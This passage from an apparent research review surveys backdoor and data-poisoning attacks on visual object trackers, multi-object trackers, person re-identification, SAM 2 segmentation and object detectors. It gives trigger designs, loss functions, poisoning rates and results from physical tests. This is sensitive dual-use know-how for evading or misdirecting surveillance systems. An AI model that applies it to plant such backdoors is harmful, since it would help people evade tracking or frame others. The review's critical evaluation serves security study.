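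A single frame can do this much because the first frame supplies the template. If it contains the trigger, the tracker compares every later frame with a distorted reference. Li and colleagues put more weight on how the disturbance carries over from frame to frame, with stronger disturbances taking longer to fade. In support, they show that raising the poisoning rate on SiamFC from 2 to 10 percent increased the feature loss from 0.5 to 8.5 and cut precision under a one-frame attack from 64 to 11 percent. Both mechanisms may contribute, but the results can't separate them because all of the accuracy tests put the trigger in the first frame. The tests also don't show what happens if a target first displays the trigger halfway through a video.

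Some backdoored trackers jump to another object, others produce a box that is far too large or small, and in some videos the tracker loses the target and later drifts back onto it by chance. The attack can also make a tracker less accurate on clean videos. SiamRPN++ lost more than 7 points of AUC on OTB100 and 13 on GOT10K, a benchmark with a wide range of moving objects. A customer who compared those scores with the published ones would have reason to be suspicious. SiamFC++ lost less than 2 points on both benchmarks.

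### When the attacker can only change the data

Huang and colleagues assumed that the attacker has no access to the training program. Such an attacker cannot use the feature loss or flip the labels of candidate boxes, which the program generates as it runs. The attacker can still choose where to put the trigger in each picture, and their attack, BadTrack, uses this choice in place of a false label.

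The backdoor is planted by placing the trigger close to the target in training pictures, but outside every candidate box that could count as positive. The program then labels every box containing the trigger as background, and after enough such pictures the tracker learns to treat the trigger as a sign of background. To attack, someone places the trigger on the target, and this learned association outweighs the target's resemblance to the template. During training, a trigger far from the target has no effect because the program crops it away. A trigger on the target works against an attacker who wants the tracker to fail, because most of the candidate boxes that contain it count as positive and the tracker learns to treat it as part of what it should follow.

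This is clean-label poisoning, so a reviewer who checks whether each box fits its object will find no errors. However, Huang and colleagues did not try to hide the trigger, a small chessboard, and anyone who looks at the rest of the image can see it.

For comparison, they tried dirty-label poisoning. They stamped the chessboard on the target and moved the annotated box to one side, so that the trigger again lay outside the box. The AUC figures are for LaSOT at a 10 percent poisoning rate. OSTrack is the one-stream Transformer.

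| Tracker | Training data | No trigger | Trigger on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | Unpoisoned | 47.88 | 44.83 |
| | Clean-label | 49.25 | 19.51 |
| | Dirty-label | 46.88 | 7.24 |
| OSTrack | Unpoisoned | 68.11 | 67.48 |
| | Clean-label | 68.85 | 17.49 |
| | Dirty-label | 68.11 | 67.78 |

The clean-label attack worked on both trackers, although correct labels usually make poisoning harder in image classification. False labels worked better than clean labels against SiamRPN++ but had no effect on OSTrack. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the image each design uses at once. A Siamese tracker evaluates each candidate from a local region, so a wrong label on that region has a direct effect. OSTrack learns from all patches of the search region together, which they think makes it more robust to labelling errors.

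Their attention maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence the result, are consistent with the scores. After dirty-label training, OSTrack's attention stayed on the target despite the trigger, but after clean-label training the trigger drew it away. This confirms that dirty-label training failed to plant a backdoor, though it doesn't establish why. Another possible cause is a module in OSTrack that discards patches likely to be background. Huang and colleagues tested the tracker without this module, and dirty-label poisoning still failed.

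BadTrack needs the trigger for much longer than FSBA does. In the tests, the first frame was clean and every later frame carried the chessboard. The attack was much weaker when only every second frame carried it. A clean first frame corresponds to a person who uncovers a printed pattern only after an operator has selected them, which is convenient for an attacker. But the clean template also means that the tracker will probably find the target again once the trigger is gone, if the target is still inside the search region.

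This difference complicates Huang and colleagues' comparison of the two attacks. They call the attacks comparable on SiamRPN++, reporting that FSBA reduced the AUC on LaSOT to 5.61 and dirty-label BadTrack reduced it to 7.24. But for those figures, the trigger appeared in the first tenth of each video's frames for FSBA and in every frame but the first for BadTrack. BadTrack's advantages are that it needs less access and does less harm to tracking on clean video. It lowered SiamRPN++'s average overlap on GOT10K by 2 points, compared with 13 for FSBA.

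The size of the trigger also matters. Huang and colleagues set its side to 15 percent of $\sqrt{wh}$ for a target of width $w$ and height $h$. For a pedestrian 1.75 metres tall and half a metre wide, that gives a square with sides of about 14 centimetres. Triggers with a fixed size in pixels did badly, because a 10-pixel trigger was too weak on large targets and a 20-pixel trigger covered so much of the small ones that the unpoisoned tracker also failed. A printed pattern would partly avoid this problem, because its size in the image changes with that of the object carrying it.

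More complex patterns were also more effective. With SiamRPN++ on LaSOT, a plain white square lowered the AUC to 28.05, the chessboard to 19.51 and a patch of random colours to 9.13. Unpoisoned trackers scored between 43 and 46 with the same three patterns.

The target's surroundings also affect the outcome. OSTrack usually moved off the triggered target and tended to switch to a similar object if one was nearby. Sometimes it followed only the half of the target without the chessboard. When the background was nearly empty, it often kept tracking the target, because even a triggered target resembled the template more than a blank surface did. One exception was a white fox against a white background, which the tracker lost.

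Like FSBA, BadTrack survived the fine-tuning and simple image changes tested as defences, but it had little effect on DiMP, a tracker that keeps adjusting itself during the video. Its most demanding requirement is a poisoning rate of one sample in ten, which is feasible for someone who runs a mirror of a whole dataset but much less so for someone who contributes a few files.

### Making the tracker follow the trigger

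*TAT* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a targeted attack in which the tracker keeps producing a plausible box, but around the trigger instead of the target. An operator may be less likely to notice this than a tracker that loses its target. Cheng's doctoral thesis, *Towards Reliable Visual Object Tracking* (2023), describes the method in full. The method again assumes complete control of training.

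A tracker searches for whatever resembles its template, so the attacker adds the trigger to both the template and the search region. When Cheng put a trigger in the search region alone, the attack had no effect. The attacker also rewrites the score map in the poisoned samples so that the trigger's position is the only correct answer.

The triggers are faint. A generator network computes a pattern from a piece of the image 64 pixels square, and the attacker blends it in at a strength of 10 or 20 percent. At that strength the copy in the template and the copy in the search region produce rather different features, and the tracker fails to match them. Cheng corrects this with a contrastive loss. If $u$ is the feature vector of the triggered template, $v$ that of the triggered search region and $v'$ that of an unrelated clean one, the loss is

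$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{u \cdot v}}{e^{u \cdot v} + e^{u \cdot v'}} .$$

This term falls as the two triggered crops become more alike and as the triggered template becomes less like the clean crop. Adding it raised the share of OTB100 frames in which SiamRPN++ put its box on the trigger from 3.2 percent, roughly what chance would produce, to 97.8 percent.

Another set of training samples has the trigger only in the template and keeps the correct answer. These samples teach the tracker to follow the real target until a trigger appears in the scene. When Cheng left them out, a trigger in the template alone lowered the AUC on the real target to 38.0, compared with 61.4 when they were included.

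In the full test on OTB100, the centre of the box lay within 20 pixels of the trigger in 97.8 percent of frames for SiamRPN++, and in 99.8 percent for both SiamFC++ and STARK, a Transformer tracker. For unpoisoned versions, the figures were 15.4, 18.9 and 0.6 percent respectively. Huang and colleagues describe TAT as an attack on Siamese trackers only, but the STARK results show that it also works outside that family.

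These near-perfect scores depend on where the trigger appeared. A program pasted it 40 pixels from the centre of the search region, which is 255 pixels wide, wherever the tracker happened to be looking. Distance matters because many trackers favour candidates near the centre, on the assumption that a target moves little between frames. If $M_p$ is a candidate's raw score and $C$ a weight that falls from 1 at the centre toward 0 at the edge, the final score in SiamRPN++ is

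$$M_f = (1 - \eta)\,M_p + \eta\,C, \qquad \eta = 0.42 .$$

When the real target is at the centre, the trigger wins only if its raw score exceeds the target's by more than

$$\frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}\,(1 - C) \approx 0.72\,(1 - C).$$

The table applies this formula to the weights that Cheng reports, next to the measured success rates for SiamRPN++.

| Distance from centre, in pixels | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
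|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $C$ | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Lead the trigger needs in raw score | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Frames with the box on the trigger | 97.8% | 89.6% | 74.4% | 54.3% | 40.2% |

An attacker in the real world would have to bring the trigger quite close to the target. Once the box has moved, the same rule helps the attacker, because the tracker centres its next search region on the trigger and gives it the highest weight. The real target is pushed toward the edge, and the tracker may never consider it again.

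### Changing the size and path of the box

Gu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Poison-Only and Targeted Backdoor Attack Against Visual Object Tracking*, showed that poisoned data alone can also steer a tracker's predicted box. In their dirty-label version, the attacker moves the annotated box onto the trigger. In the clean-label version, the attacker places the trigger on the real target and leaves the box correct. BadTrack has to avoid placing the trigger on the target, because that makes the trigger part of the target's appearance. The targeted attack relies on this effect, because a tracker that has learned to treat the trigger as the target will follow it.

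Gu and colleagues wanted to enlarge or shrink the box, move it along a chosen path, or do both together. Judging by their results, the two measures they use seem to work as follows. The size ratio is the size of the reported box relative to its normal size, so a value near 1 means no change. The slope is the rate at which the box drifts across the image, so a value near 0 means the box stays in place. Each attack has a setting for how strongly the attacker tries to change the box. The attacker chooses a size setting below 1 to shrink the box or above 1 to enlarge it, and a higher path setting to make it drift faster.

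They also compared poisoning random frames from many videos with poisoning every frame of selected videos. The table gives results for SiamFC++ on GOT10K.

| Training data | Size ratio at setting 0.90 | Size ratio at setting 1.10 | Slope at setting 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 1.051 | 1.071 | 0.059 |
| Random frames, dirty-label | 0.743 | 1.544 | 0.276 |
| Random frames, clean-label | 1.002 | 1.351 | 0.150 |
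| Whole videos, dirty-label | 0.732 | 1.781 | 0.291 |
| Whole videos, clean-label | 0.728 | 1.733 | 0.291 |

When whole videos were poisoned, correct labels were about as effective as false ones, but when random frames were poisoned, the clean-label attack barely shrank the box. This is probably because trackers train on pairs of frames from the same video. If the whole video is poisoned, both frames contain the trigger and the tracker learns to match one copy with the other. If the poisoned frames are scattered, a triggered frame is usually paired with a clean one.

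The combined attacks follow the same pattern. Gu and colleagues tried to shrink and move SiamRPN++'s box at the same time on GOT10K. Poisoning random frames with clean labels gave a slope of 0.040, the same as in the unpoisoned tracker. Poisoning whole videos raised the slope to 0.066 with clean labels and 0.076 with false labels.

Several entries in the published tables look like misprints. The size ratio for an unpoisoned SiamRPN++ is given as 0.120, but neighbouring entries suggest 1.120. An attack meant to shrink the box on SiamFC++ has a ratio of 1.736, which is probably a misprint for 0.736. Two size ratios for SiamFC++ on OTB100 repeat those of a different attack. In the path results for SiamRPN++ on GOT10K, the rows for random frames and whole videos are identical, so they can't be used to compare the two. None of the figures quoted here comes from these entries.

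A shrinking or drifting box is arguably more dangerous than a lost target, because the output still looks normal for a while. It may also be harder to produce with a printed pattern. If the box copies the trigger's size and position, the attacker has to control both from frame to frame. That is easy in an edited video, but with a printed sheet the attacker would have to move the sheet in a planned way relative to the camera.

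The most recent attack, *TSBA* (Zhang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), uses two-stage poisoning to put triggers both on the target and in a selected part of the background, again without access to the training program. The attacker also optimises the trigger pattern beforehand, using a contrastive loss and a total variation loss, which smooths the pattern by penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. TSBA reportedly outperformed earlier attacks on Siamese trackers, Transformer trackers and trackers that use temporal information. Huang and colleagues had speculated that temporal information would protect a tracker, but this result suggests that it isn't a dependable defence.

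### Which triggers were real objects?

Only FSBA and TAT come with tests in front of a camera, and neither test produced a success rate.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Intended effect | Physical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSBA | Whole training process | Tracker fails | Printed trigger in two phone videos |
| BadTrack | Training data | Tracker fails | None, edited video only |
| TAT | Whole training process | Box follows the trigger | Printed trigger in the scene, digital trigger in the template |
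| Gu and colleagues | Training data | Box changes size or path | None in the results, which are for benchmark videos |
| TSBA | Training data | Targeted failure | None mentioned in the abstract |

For FSBA, Li and colleagues printed their square trigger, attached it to an iPad and to a person, and filmed each with a smartphone. They ran a clean and a backdoored SiamFC++ on the recordings. In both scenes, the backdoored tracker's boxes were much smaller than the target, and in the iPad video it ended up tracking the wrong object.

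The test shows that the trigger can survive printing and filming, but not how often the attack works. Even if the two scenes were a random sample of real situations, an attack that succeeds 22 percent of the time would succeed in both about one time in twenty. Li and colleagues also chose the scenes themselves and didn't systematically vary distance, lighting or angle. Because a square attached to an object stays there after the first frame, the videos don't test whether one triggered frame would be enough in a physical attack.

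Cheng tested TAT with a live camera and a laptop. A backdoored SiamFC++ followed a person until someone brought a printed trigger into view. The box then moved to the paper and stayed on it as the paper turned, tilted and changed in apparent size. Cheng credits this to the tracker's preference for central candidates, which helps it stay on the trigger once the box has moved there. In a side-by-side trial on SiamRPN++, a variant trained with random rotation, brightness changes, blur and noise coped better with such disturbances. Cheng shows selected frames in the thesis and links to the full video, but doesn't count successes and failures.

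The TAT demonstration has a larger gap. The printed sheet supplied only one of the two triggers the attack needs, and Cheng added the other to the template digitally. An attacker without access to the tracker's software would have to get a second printed pattern into the first frame, close enough to the target to fall inside the template. No published result shows whether that works.

A trigger edited into video has easily overlooked advantages over a physical one. BadTrack's chessboard always faces the camera directly and appears in front of everything else, including any object hiding the target. On the OTB100 videos with occlusion, an unpoisoned OSTrack scored slightly higher with the chessboard (66.7) than without it (65.9). The pasted square may have marked the target's position while the target was hidden, but a printed square would have been hidden too.

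## How have backdoors been planted in multi-object trackers?

Two studies have planted backdoors in complete multi-object trackers, both by poisoning only the training data. *Towards Robust Dual-Trigger Physical Backdoor Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking* combines two triggers with different effects and includes tests in real scenes. In *Towards invisible backdoor attacks on multi-object tracking via suppressed feature learning*, Zhang and Lang (2026) use barely visible triggers that differ from image to image to make objects escape tracking.

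| | Dual-trigger study | Zhang and Lang |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | A few video frames | A small portion of the training set |
| Trigger | Two optimised patterns | A separate pattern for each sample |
| Effect | One trigger makes the object disappear, the other resizes its box | The object escapes tracking |
| Trackers | State-of-the-art models, not named | Tracking by detection, and joint detection and tracking |
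| Tests in real scenes | Yes | None mentioned |
| Tests against defences | Yes, defences not named | Yes, defences not named |

According to their abstracts, both attacks significantly degrade tracking. Neither abstract gives a clean or triggered score, a poisoning rate, or a dataset name, so the size of the effect is unclear. Zhang and Lang describe their attack as robust against several potential defences. The abstract doesn't name these defences, which could range from light retraining to methods designed for trackers.

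### Two triggers in one tracker

With two triggers, the attacker can disrupt association by either removing a box or resizing it. A removed box has to stay missing until the tracker deletes the track. A resized box can break the match immediately, or leave the track unbroken but with the wrong dimensions.

However, the network may confuse the two triggers, because both are patterns on the same kinds of object and the training set contains only a few examples of each. If the network's features for them are similar, it may learn one rule for both, and an object whose box should have shrunk will sometimes disappear instead. The dual-trigger study therefore uses a contrastive loss to optimise the patterns. Zhang and colleagues also used a contrastive loss in TSBA, their attack on single-object trackers, but here it must also separate the two triggers' effects.

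The abstract contains no formula, but the loss that Cheng used for TAT shows how such a term can work. Let $u$ and $v$ be the features of two images with the same trigger, and $v'$ those of an image with the other trigger. If $u \cdot v$ and $u \cdot v'$ are equal, the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If $u \cdot v$ exceeds $u \cdot v'$ by 3, the loss falls to about 0.05. Minimising the loss pushes the two triggers apart in the network's features, which makes it easier for the network to learn a separate response to each.

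The study also applies various transformations to the triggers to simulate physical conditions. The usual way to do this is to choose the pattern $t$ that works best on average over random changes $g$, such as rotation, scaling or dimming:

$$\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\mathcal{L}(g(t))\big].$$

A pattern that works only when it is sharp and faces the camera then scores badly, and the search moves on to sturdier ones.

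A poison-only attacker doesn't know which tracker the victim will train, so they have to run this search on a substitute model. The attack therefore works only if triggers optimised on one model also work on another, a property called transferability. The study examines transferability, but its abstract gives no results.

The physical tests in the dual-trigger study are the most direct evidence that a real pattern can activate a backdoor in a multi-object tracker. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of scenes, whether the success rate counts frames or tracks, and how an unpoisoned tracker handled the same patterns. The comparison with an unpoisoned tracker is especially important for resizing, because a large sheet of paper across someone's legs may shorten the bounding box even without a backdoor.

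Overall tracking scores can also make it hard to compare the two effects. Benchmarks usually count a box as correct for MOTA if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5. A box that shrinks about its centre to less than 71 percent of its proper width and height fails this test, and MOTA then counts two errors, a missed object and a false box. MOTA is 0 if every object disappears and −1 if every box is too small. A resizing trigger can therefore look more damaging than a disappearance trigger, even though an operator can still see where everyone is.

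### Triggers that change with the image

For each sample, Zhang and Lang's attacker computes a new trigger from the network's feature maps at several scales.

Feature maps are grids of numbers that show how strongly each part of an image matches the patterns a network has learned. Detectors compute them at several resolutions, with fine maps for small objects and coarse ones for large objects. A trigger that weakens an object's features on only one map may fail because the detector can still find the object on another. This is probably why Zhang and Lang work on several scales at once.

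Suppressing the features may also help to plant the backdoor. If a person remains clearly recognisable in a poisoned image, their features are strong evidence that someone is there, and the network may treat the poisoned annotation as noise. Weakening those features makes the trigger the easiest thing for the network to learn from.

A pattern that suppresses features may also work on an unpoisoned tracker, as an ordinary adversarial attack. This makes a control test on an unpoisoned tracker even more important than it is for a plain printed square, which disturbs such a tracker mostly by covering something.

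Zhang and Lang choose which frames to poison by analysing the motion between frames, probably because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. At 30 frames per second, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves less than 5 centimetres between frames. If the attacker poisoned both frames instead of one, the network would learn little more from twice as many poisoned frames. The abstract doesn't specify whether the method favours frames with more or less motion.

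A trigger of this kind is much harder to bring into a real scene than a printed one. A printed pattern $t$ is the same in every image, but a sample-specific trigger is a function of the image:

$$x' = x + \delta(x).$$

The attacker can compute the trigger $\delta(x)$ only after the camera has recorded the image $x$. By the next frame the person has moved and a different trigger is needed, but the pattern on a printed shirt can't change 30 times a second.

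A trigger can also be too faint to work in physical scenes. A barely visible trigger might change each pixel by a few brightness levels out of 255. Sensor noise, video compression and shadows can cause changes at least as large, and a printer may not reproduce such small differences. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their phone videos by using a coarse black-and-white square, which remains recognisable after printing and filming. *PapMOT*, a study of adversarial patches against multi-object trackers, likewise describes pixel-level noise as ineffective in physical scenes and uses printed patches instead. However, *CIS-BA* (2025), a study of backdoors in detectors, shows physical triggers that failed when the lighting or viewing angle changed.

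In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Dynamic Triggers against Person Re-identification* (2022), the attacker adds a different imperceptible trigger to each poisoned image. The trained network then recognises anyone whose image contains a trigger as a chosen target person. This attack also cannot be applied in a physical scene, so Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used only edited images when they compared it with their own in *DiffPhysBA*.

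Zhang and Lang's attack is therefore mainly a threat where someone can edit the video before it reaches the tracker. An attacker with that much access could also paint a person out of the picture, but a human viewer will hardly notice the trigger, and using it may take less work. The study is still relevant to physical attacks because it reports that a small amount of poisoned data can make objects escape a whole tracker, despite the tolerance built into association.

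### A purple bag that changes who someone is

An attacker could also poison the re-identification network of a tracker that matches people by appearance. The evidence comes from re-identification models tested outside any multi-object tracker.

A re-identification model receives a picture of one person, the query, and ranks a gallery of other pictures by how similar they look. Sun and colleagues wanted the model to match anyone carrying a purple shoulder bag to a particular target person. The attacker controls only the training data. To poison a picture, the attacker uses a pose estimator to find the area between shoulder and wrist, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to paint a bag there. A second re-identification model guides the painting so that the bag fits the style of the picture and the person stays recognisable. The attacker later triggers the backdoor by carrying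 a real bag past the camera.

Sun and colleagues poisoned 20 percent of the training data, twice the rate BadTrack needed, and tested six models. For the physical test, they collected 2,478 images of 141 volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without the bag. The table gives the results for models trained on Market-1501, a standard collection of pedestrian images. The success rate is the share of query images for which the target person is among the ten highest-ranked matches.

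| Model | Target in top ten, painted bag | Target in top ten, real bag | True person in top ten, real bag, unpoisoned model | True person in top ten, real bag, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 96.4% | 94.4% | 61.2% | 7.5% |
| ConvNext | 96.8% | 91.8% | 53.0% | 11.2% |
| AGW | 95.7% | 82.3% | 15.3% | 6.4% |
| BoT | 96.5% | 84.1% | 19.0% | 7.0% |
| PCB | 95.8% | 69.4% | 52.4% | 14.2% |
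| HRNet-18 | 96.4% | 82.5% | 53.4% | 16.6% |

The real bag worked on every model, though usually less well than the painted one. Sun and colleagues summarise the physical success rate as above 90 percent, but only two of their twelve combinations of model and training set reached that level. The other ten ranged from 69 to 89 percent.

The right-hand columns give clean-model results as a control for evasion. With the bag present in both cases, poisoning lowered Swin's chance of finding the true person by 54 percentage points. The clean AGW model already failed 85 percent of the time, so poisoning could add little. Sun and colleagues attribute the weak clean results to the difference between the training pictures and their own footage. They give no clean-model rate for impersonation, but chance alone can't explain the impersonation results. If a model picked ten different volunteers at random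 out of 141, a particular person would be among them about 7 percent of the time.

The attack worked much better when the painted bag looked more realistic. Against PCB, the physical success rate was 43.8 percent when a picture of a bag was pasted into the training images, 57.9 percent with the diffusion model without guidance, and 69.4 percent with the full method. Hats and shoes also worked as triggers, with success rates above 90 percent, but Sun and colleagues tested them only in edited images.

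Two defences did little against the bag. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are mostly active on triggered images, weakened the attack only when it also reduced normal accuracy. CBD trains one model to learn the backdoor, then trains a second to avoid what the first learned. It lowered the attack's physical success rate from 94.4 to 86.5 percent on Swin and from 69.4 to 66.8 percent on PCB. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the trigger's resemblance to normal pedestrian features.

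### What a false appearance would do to a track

A top-ten ranking is a looser test than a tracker's matching, because a tracker assigns each detection to at most one track. In an additional experiment, Sun and colleagues trained models on computer-generated people and tested them on 50 virtual characters with the bag. The poisoned Swin model put the target in the top ten for 56 percent of queries, but it also put the true person there for 86 percent. These figures total 142 percent, so both were in the top ten for at least 42 percent of queries. The results don't show whether the target or the true person ranked higher, which would matter in association.

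Position also protects a tracker. Suppose someone picks up the purple bag while in view of a tracker like Yang and colleagues', where each new appearance vector has a weight of one tenth in the running average. If nobody else is near, the forecast position still leads to the right track, and the tracker begins to store the false appearance under the old identity number. After $n$ frames, the share of the new appearance in the average is

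$$1 - 0.9^n,$$

which is 52 percent after seven frames and 90 percent after 22. In less than a second, the tracker has adapted to the bag. A person who carries the bag from the beginning causes even less trouble, because the stored vector and the new ones agree from the start.

The attack should be most dangerous when position does little to help the tracker tell people apart. Two people who both carry the bag might be hard to distinguish as they cross. Someone who returns after a gap might be matched to the target's lost track. In a system that follows people from one camera to another, appearance may be the main clue, and a poisoned network could add the attacker's movements to someone else's record. These three cases are inferences from how trackers work. *BankTweak* partly supports them by showing that false appearance vectors can cause lasting identity switches, but it produces those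 vectors by editing the video.

### Trackers that learn association

Neither direct study specifically reports a backdoor in a query-propagation tracker. Zhang and Lang's tests on joint detection and tracking may not cover this design, because researchers also use that term for systems such as FairMOT, which link detections across frames in a separate step.

An attacker could poison a tracker that learns association by changing the identity labels in its training data. An ordinary detector learns only from boxes and classes, so its annotations can't teach it to swap two people's identities. A query-propagation tracker learns from video clips in which every box also has an identity number. An attacker could swap two people's numbers after one of them displays a trigger and leave every box correct, so a reviewer who checked single frames would see nothing wrong.

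It is an open question whether a tracker would learn the swap from a small share of poisoned clips. People would still keep their identities in most training clips, and the trigger would have to outweigh both what the tracker learns from those clips and the history stored in each track query.

### Models that follow objects by their outlines

Video segmentation models follow an object by marking all the pixels that belong to it, which together are called a mask. SAM 2 is the best known. A user selects an object with a click, a box or a mask, and the model follows it through the video using a memory of earlier frames. SAM 2 works much like a single-object tracker, but developers also build multi-object trackers on it, such as SAM2MOT.

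Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, first tried ordinary poisoning on SAM 2. They placed a small single-coloured square in the bottom right corner of 5 percent of the training frames and replaced the correct masks with empty ones. The backdoored model was supposed to lose the object whenever the square appeared, but it almost never did.

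They attribute this to the prompt, which already directs the model to the right object. Training updated the image encoder, which extracts features, in similar directions for clean and triggered frames, so the encoder learned no separate representation of the trigger. A similar problem had occurred during the development of FSBA, when falsified labels left the backbone of SiamFC++ almost unchanged.

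The solution is similar too. Zhang and colleagues' attack, BadVSFM, changes the encoder directly and therefore needs control of the training. Let $f$ be the encoder under attack, $f'$ a clean copy, and $x^*$ an image that the attacker has chosen. The first stage minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{triggered}}\,\lVert f(x) - f'(x^*) \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\,\lVert f(x) - f'(x) \rVert_2^2 .$$

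The first term gives all triggered frames the features of the chosen image, whatever they contain. The second keeps the features of clean frames unchanged. In the next stage, the attacker trains the mask decoder to output an empty mask for triggered frames, whatever kind of prompt is used.

The table gives results for the square trigger on DAVIS, a benchmark of short videos. The success rate is the share of triggered frames with an empty mask. J&F, measured here on clean video, is a score from 0 to 1 that averages mask overlap and contour accuracy.

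| Prompt | Success, unpoisoned | Success, ordinary poisoning | Success, BadVSFM | J&F, unpoisoned | J&F, BadVSFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 2.1% | 3.5% | 93.0% | 0.526 | 0.377 |
| Box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.2% | 0.729 | 0.586 |
| Mask | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.3% | 0.740 | 0.643 |

When Zhang and colleagues trained only the decoder, the attack succeeded just 3.9 percent of the time with point prompts. Training only the encoder gave a success rate of 94.4 percent but did more harm to performance on clean video. Training the encoder thus produces most of the backdoor, and the decoder stage repairs much of the damage to normal performance.

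The repair is incomplete, because on DAVIS the backdoored model's J&F was 13 to 28 percent below the unpoisoned model's, though Zhang and colleagues describe clean performance as largely preserved. Ordinary poisoning lowered J&F by about as much, so the loss isn't specific to BadVSFM, but a buyer with a trustworthy reference score would notice it. On LVOS, a benchmark of longer videos, the score for point prompts fell less, from 0.474 to 0.432.

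Mask prompts give the best protection, probably because an exact outline in the first frame leaves less room for error. This protection weakens as the attacker poisons more data. When the poisoning rate rose from 2 to 15 percent, the attack's success rate rose from 47 to 74 percent for mask prompts, but only from 90 to 95 percent for box prompts. The attack also worked on four models derived from SAM 2, including EdgeTAM, which is small enough to run on a phone. Zhang and colleagues found five defences, including further training and pruning, largely ineffective.

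These experiments fall short of a physical attack on a tracker. The square stays in the same corner of the picture, whereas a real object moves with the scene. To test a real-world trigger, Zhang and colleagues generated an object in the frames instead of filming one. Every test frame contains the trigger, so the model's memory never holds a clean view of the tracked object. If a person revealed the trigger halfway through a video, features stored from earlier frames might help the model keep tracking that person.

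Poisoned data alone may still work on such models, even though a plain square failed. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) attacks the original SAM, which handles still images, using falsified masks and triggers optimised on a substitute model. The attack can distort a mask, erase it or create one where there is no object, and all three variants had high success rates. In a multi-object tracker built on such a model, these effects would correspond to a resized, missing or false box, but neither study tested a complete multi-object tracker.

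## How can an ordinary object serve as a trigger?

Attackers can also use everyday objects, like the purple bag that misled re-identification networks, against detectors. A physical trigger may be a printed patch, a garment, a common object such as a mug, or an arrangement of objects in which only their relative position matters. Apart from the few tracker tests with printed patterns, the evidence on these triggers comes from object detectors, the first stage of most multi-object trackers. The success rates in the detector tests therefore measure how often bounding boxes are wrong or missing, rather than how often tracks break.

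### A patch on a traffic sign

A printed patch is the easiest trigger to make, because the attacker can paste one image file into the training pictures and print the same file for the attack. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) used a blue square on traffic signs. They assumed the attacker controls training and can add a penalty to the loss function whenever the detector still confidently recognises a sign with the square on it. They digitally poisoned half of the training images, then tested four detectors on photographs of real signs with real squares. The detectors missed 93 to 98 percent of the signs in edited images and 60 to 85 percent in the photographs.

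Poisoned data alone was far less reliable. When Dunnett and colleagues just deleted the boxes of triggered signs from the annotations, the detector DINO missed 70 percent of the photographed signs, but Faster R-CNN missed only 0.5 percent. The Faster R-CNN figure is also a rough control, because it means that covering part of a sign with the square rarely hides the sign from that detector.

They also found that researchers can overcount successes when an attack aims to make a detector name the wrong class, because the detector can report one box with the false class and another with the true class for the same object. BadDet, an attack from 2022, made Faster R-CNN report the false class for 94 percent of the photographed signs, but the detector still reported the true class for 99 percent. A multi-object tracker that follows only the true class would use the correct box to continue the track.

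### What the training images must contain

The network has more to learn when the trigger is a mug than when it is a flat patch. A mug looks different from every side, while a patch has a single design whose appearance changes only with distance, angle and light.

During training, a network can pick up any feature that separates the poisoned images from the clean ones. If every poisoned image contains the same photograph of a mug, at the same size and in the same corner, nothing trains the network to react to the mug at other sizes or in other places. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) showed that such a backdoor can fail when the trigger's size changes. They trained DETR, a Transformer-based detector, with a patch 50 pixels wide that always sat in the top left corner. The attack succeeded in 87 percent of cases when the patch kept its size and place, in about 70 percent when they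 doubled its width and height, and in fewer than 10 percent when they shrank it to 10 pixels.

Moving the patch weakened the attack even more. With patches of 10 to 40 pixels, the average success rate over 144 positions across the image was about 4 percent. In a related experiment, training with two alternating positions instead of one raised the average from 6 percent to between 17 and 47 percent, depending on the pair. The attacker therefore has to vary the patch in the training images.

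The trigger must also be the only plausible explanation for the false annotations in the images. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, studied this with image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. They searched two public collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that already appear alongside many other objects, and found jeans, chairs, wheels and chain-link fences, among others. An attacker could use such photographs unedited and change only their labels. The photographs already show the object from different sides and in different light.

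To find suitable objects, Wenger and colleagues represented each image collection as a graph, with a node for every class and a link between classes that often appear in the same picture. A good trigger has strong links to many classes. Those classes should rarely appear with one another, since the classifier might otherwise connect the false label with the wrong object. On Open Images, with a fifth of the training data poisoned, the triggers worked 68 percent of the time when the researchers enforced this rule and 63 percent when they didn't. The rule mattered more for normal accuracy, which was 72 percent with it and 58 percent without it, compared with 79 percent for an unpoisoned classifier.

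### A mug anywhere in the picture

DETOUR varies the trigger digitally. Liu and colleagues photographed a mug from several sides. During training, they pasted these views into images at random sizes and positions and changed the annotations to suit the attacker's goal. They assumed that the attacker fully controls training, and they poisoned 30 percent of the data for attacks that change an object's class and 70 percent for attacks that make objects disappear. The victim model was again DETR, now trained on COCO, which has about 118,000 training images and 80 object classes.

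The table compares DETOUR with a patch that stayed in one corner during training. It gives clean accuracy as mean average precision (mAP), which is the average of the scores for all classes. Each class's score combines the share of reported boxes that are correct with the share of true objects found. The unpoisoned detector scored 72.2 out of 100.

| Goal | Trigger | Success in the corner | Average success over all positions | Clean mAP |
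|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects disappear | Fixed patch | 96.7% | 16.2% | 71.3 |
| | DETOUR | 97.7% | 90.6% | 71.1 |
| One class disappears | Fixed patch | 99.6% | 9.7% | 71.1 |
| | DETOUR | 99.8% | 99.4% | 71.7 |
| Objects become "person" | Fixed patch | 85.2% | 4.5% | 70.5 |
| | DETOUR | 84.7% | 82.6% | 70.2 |

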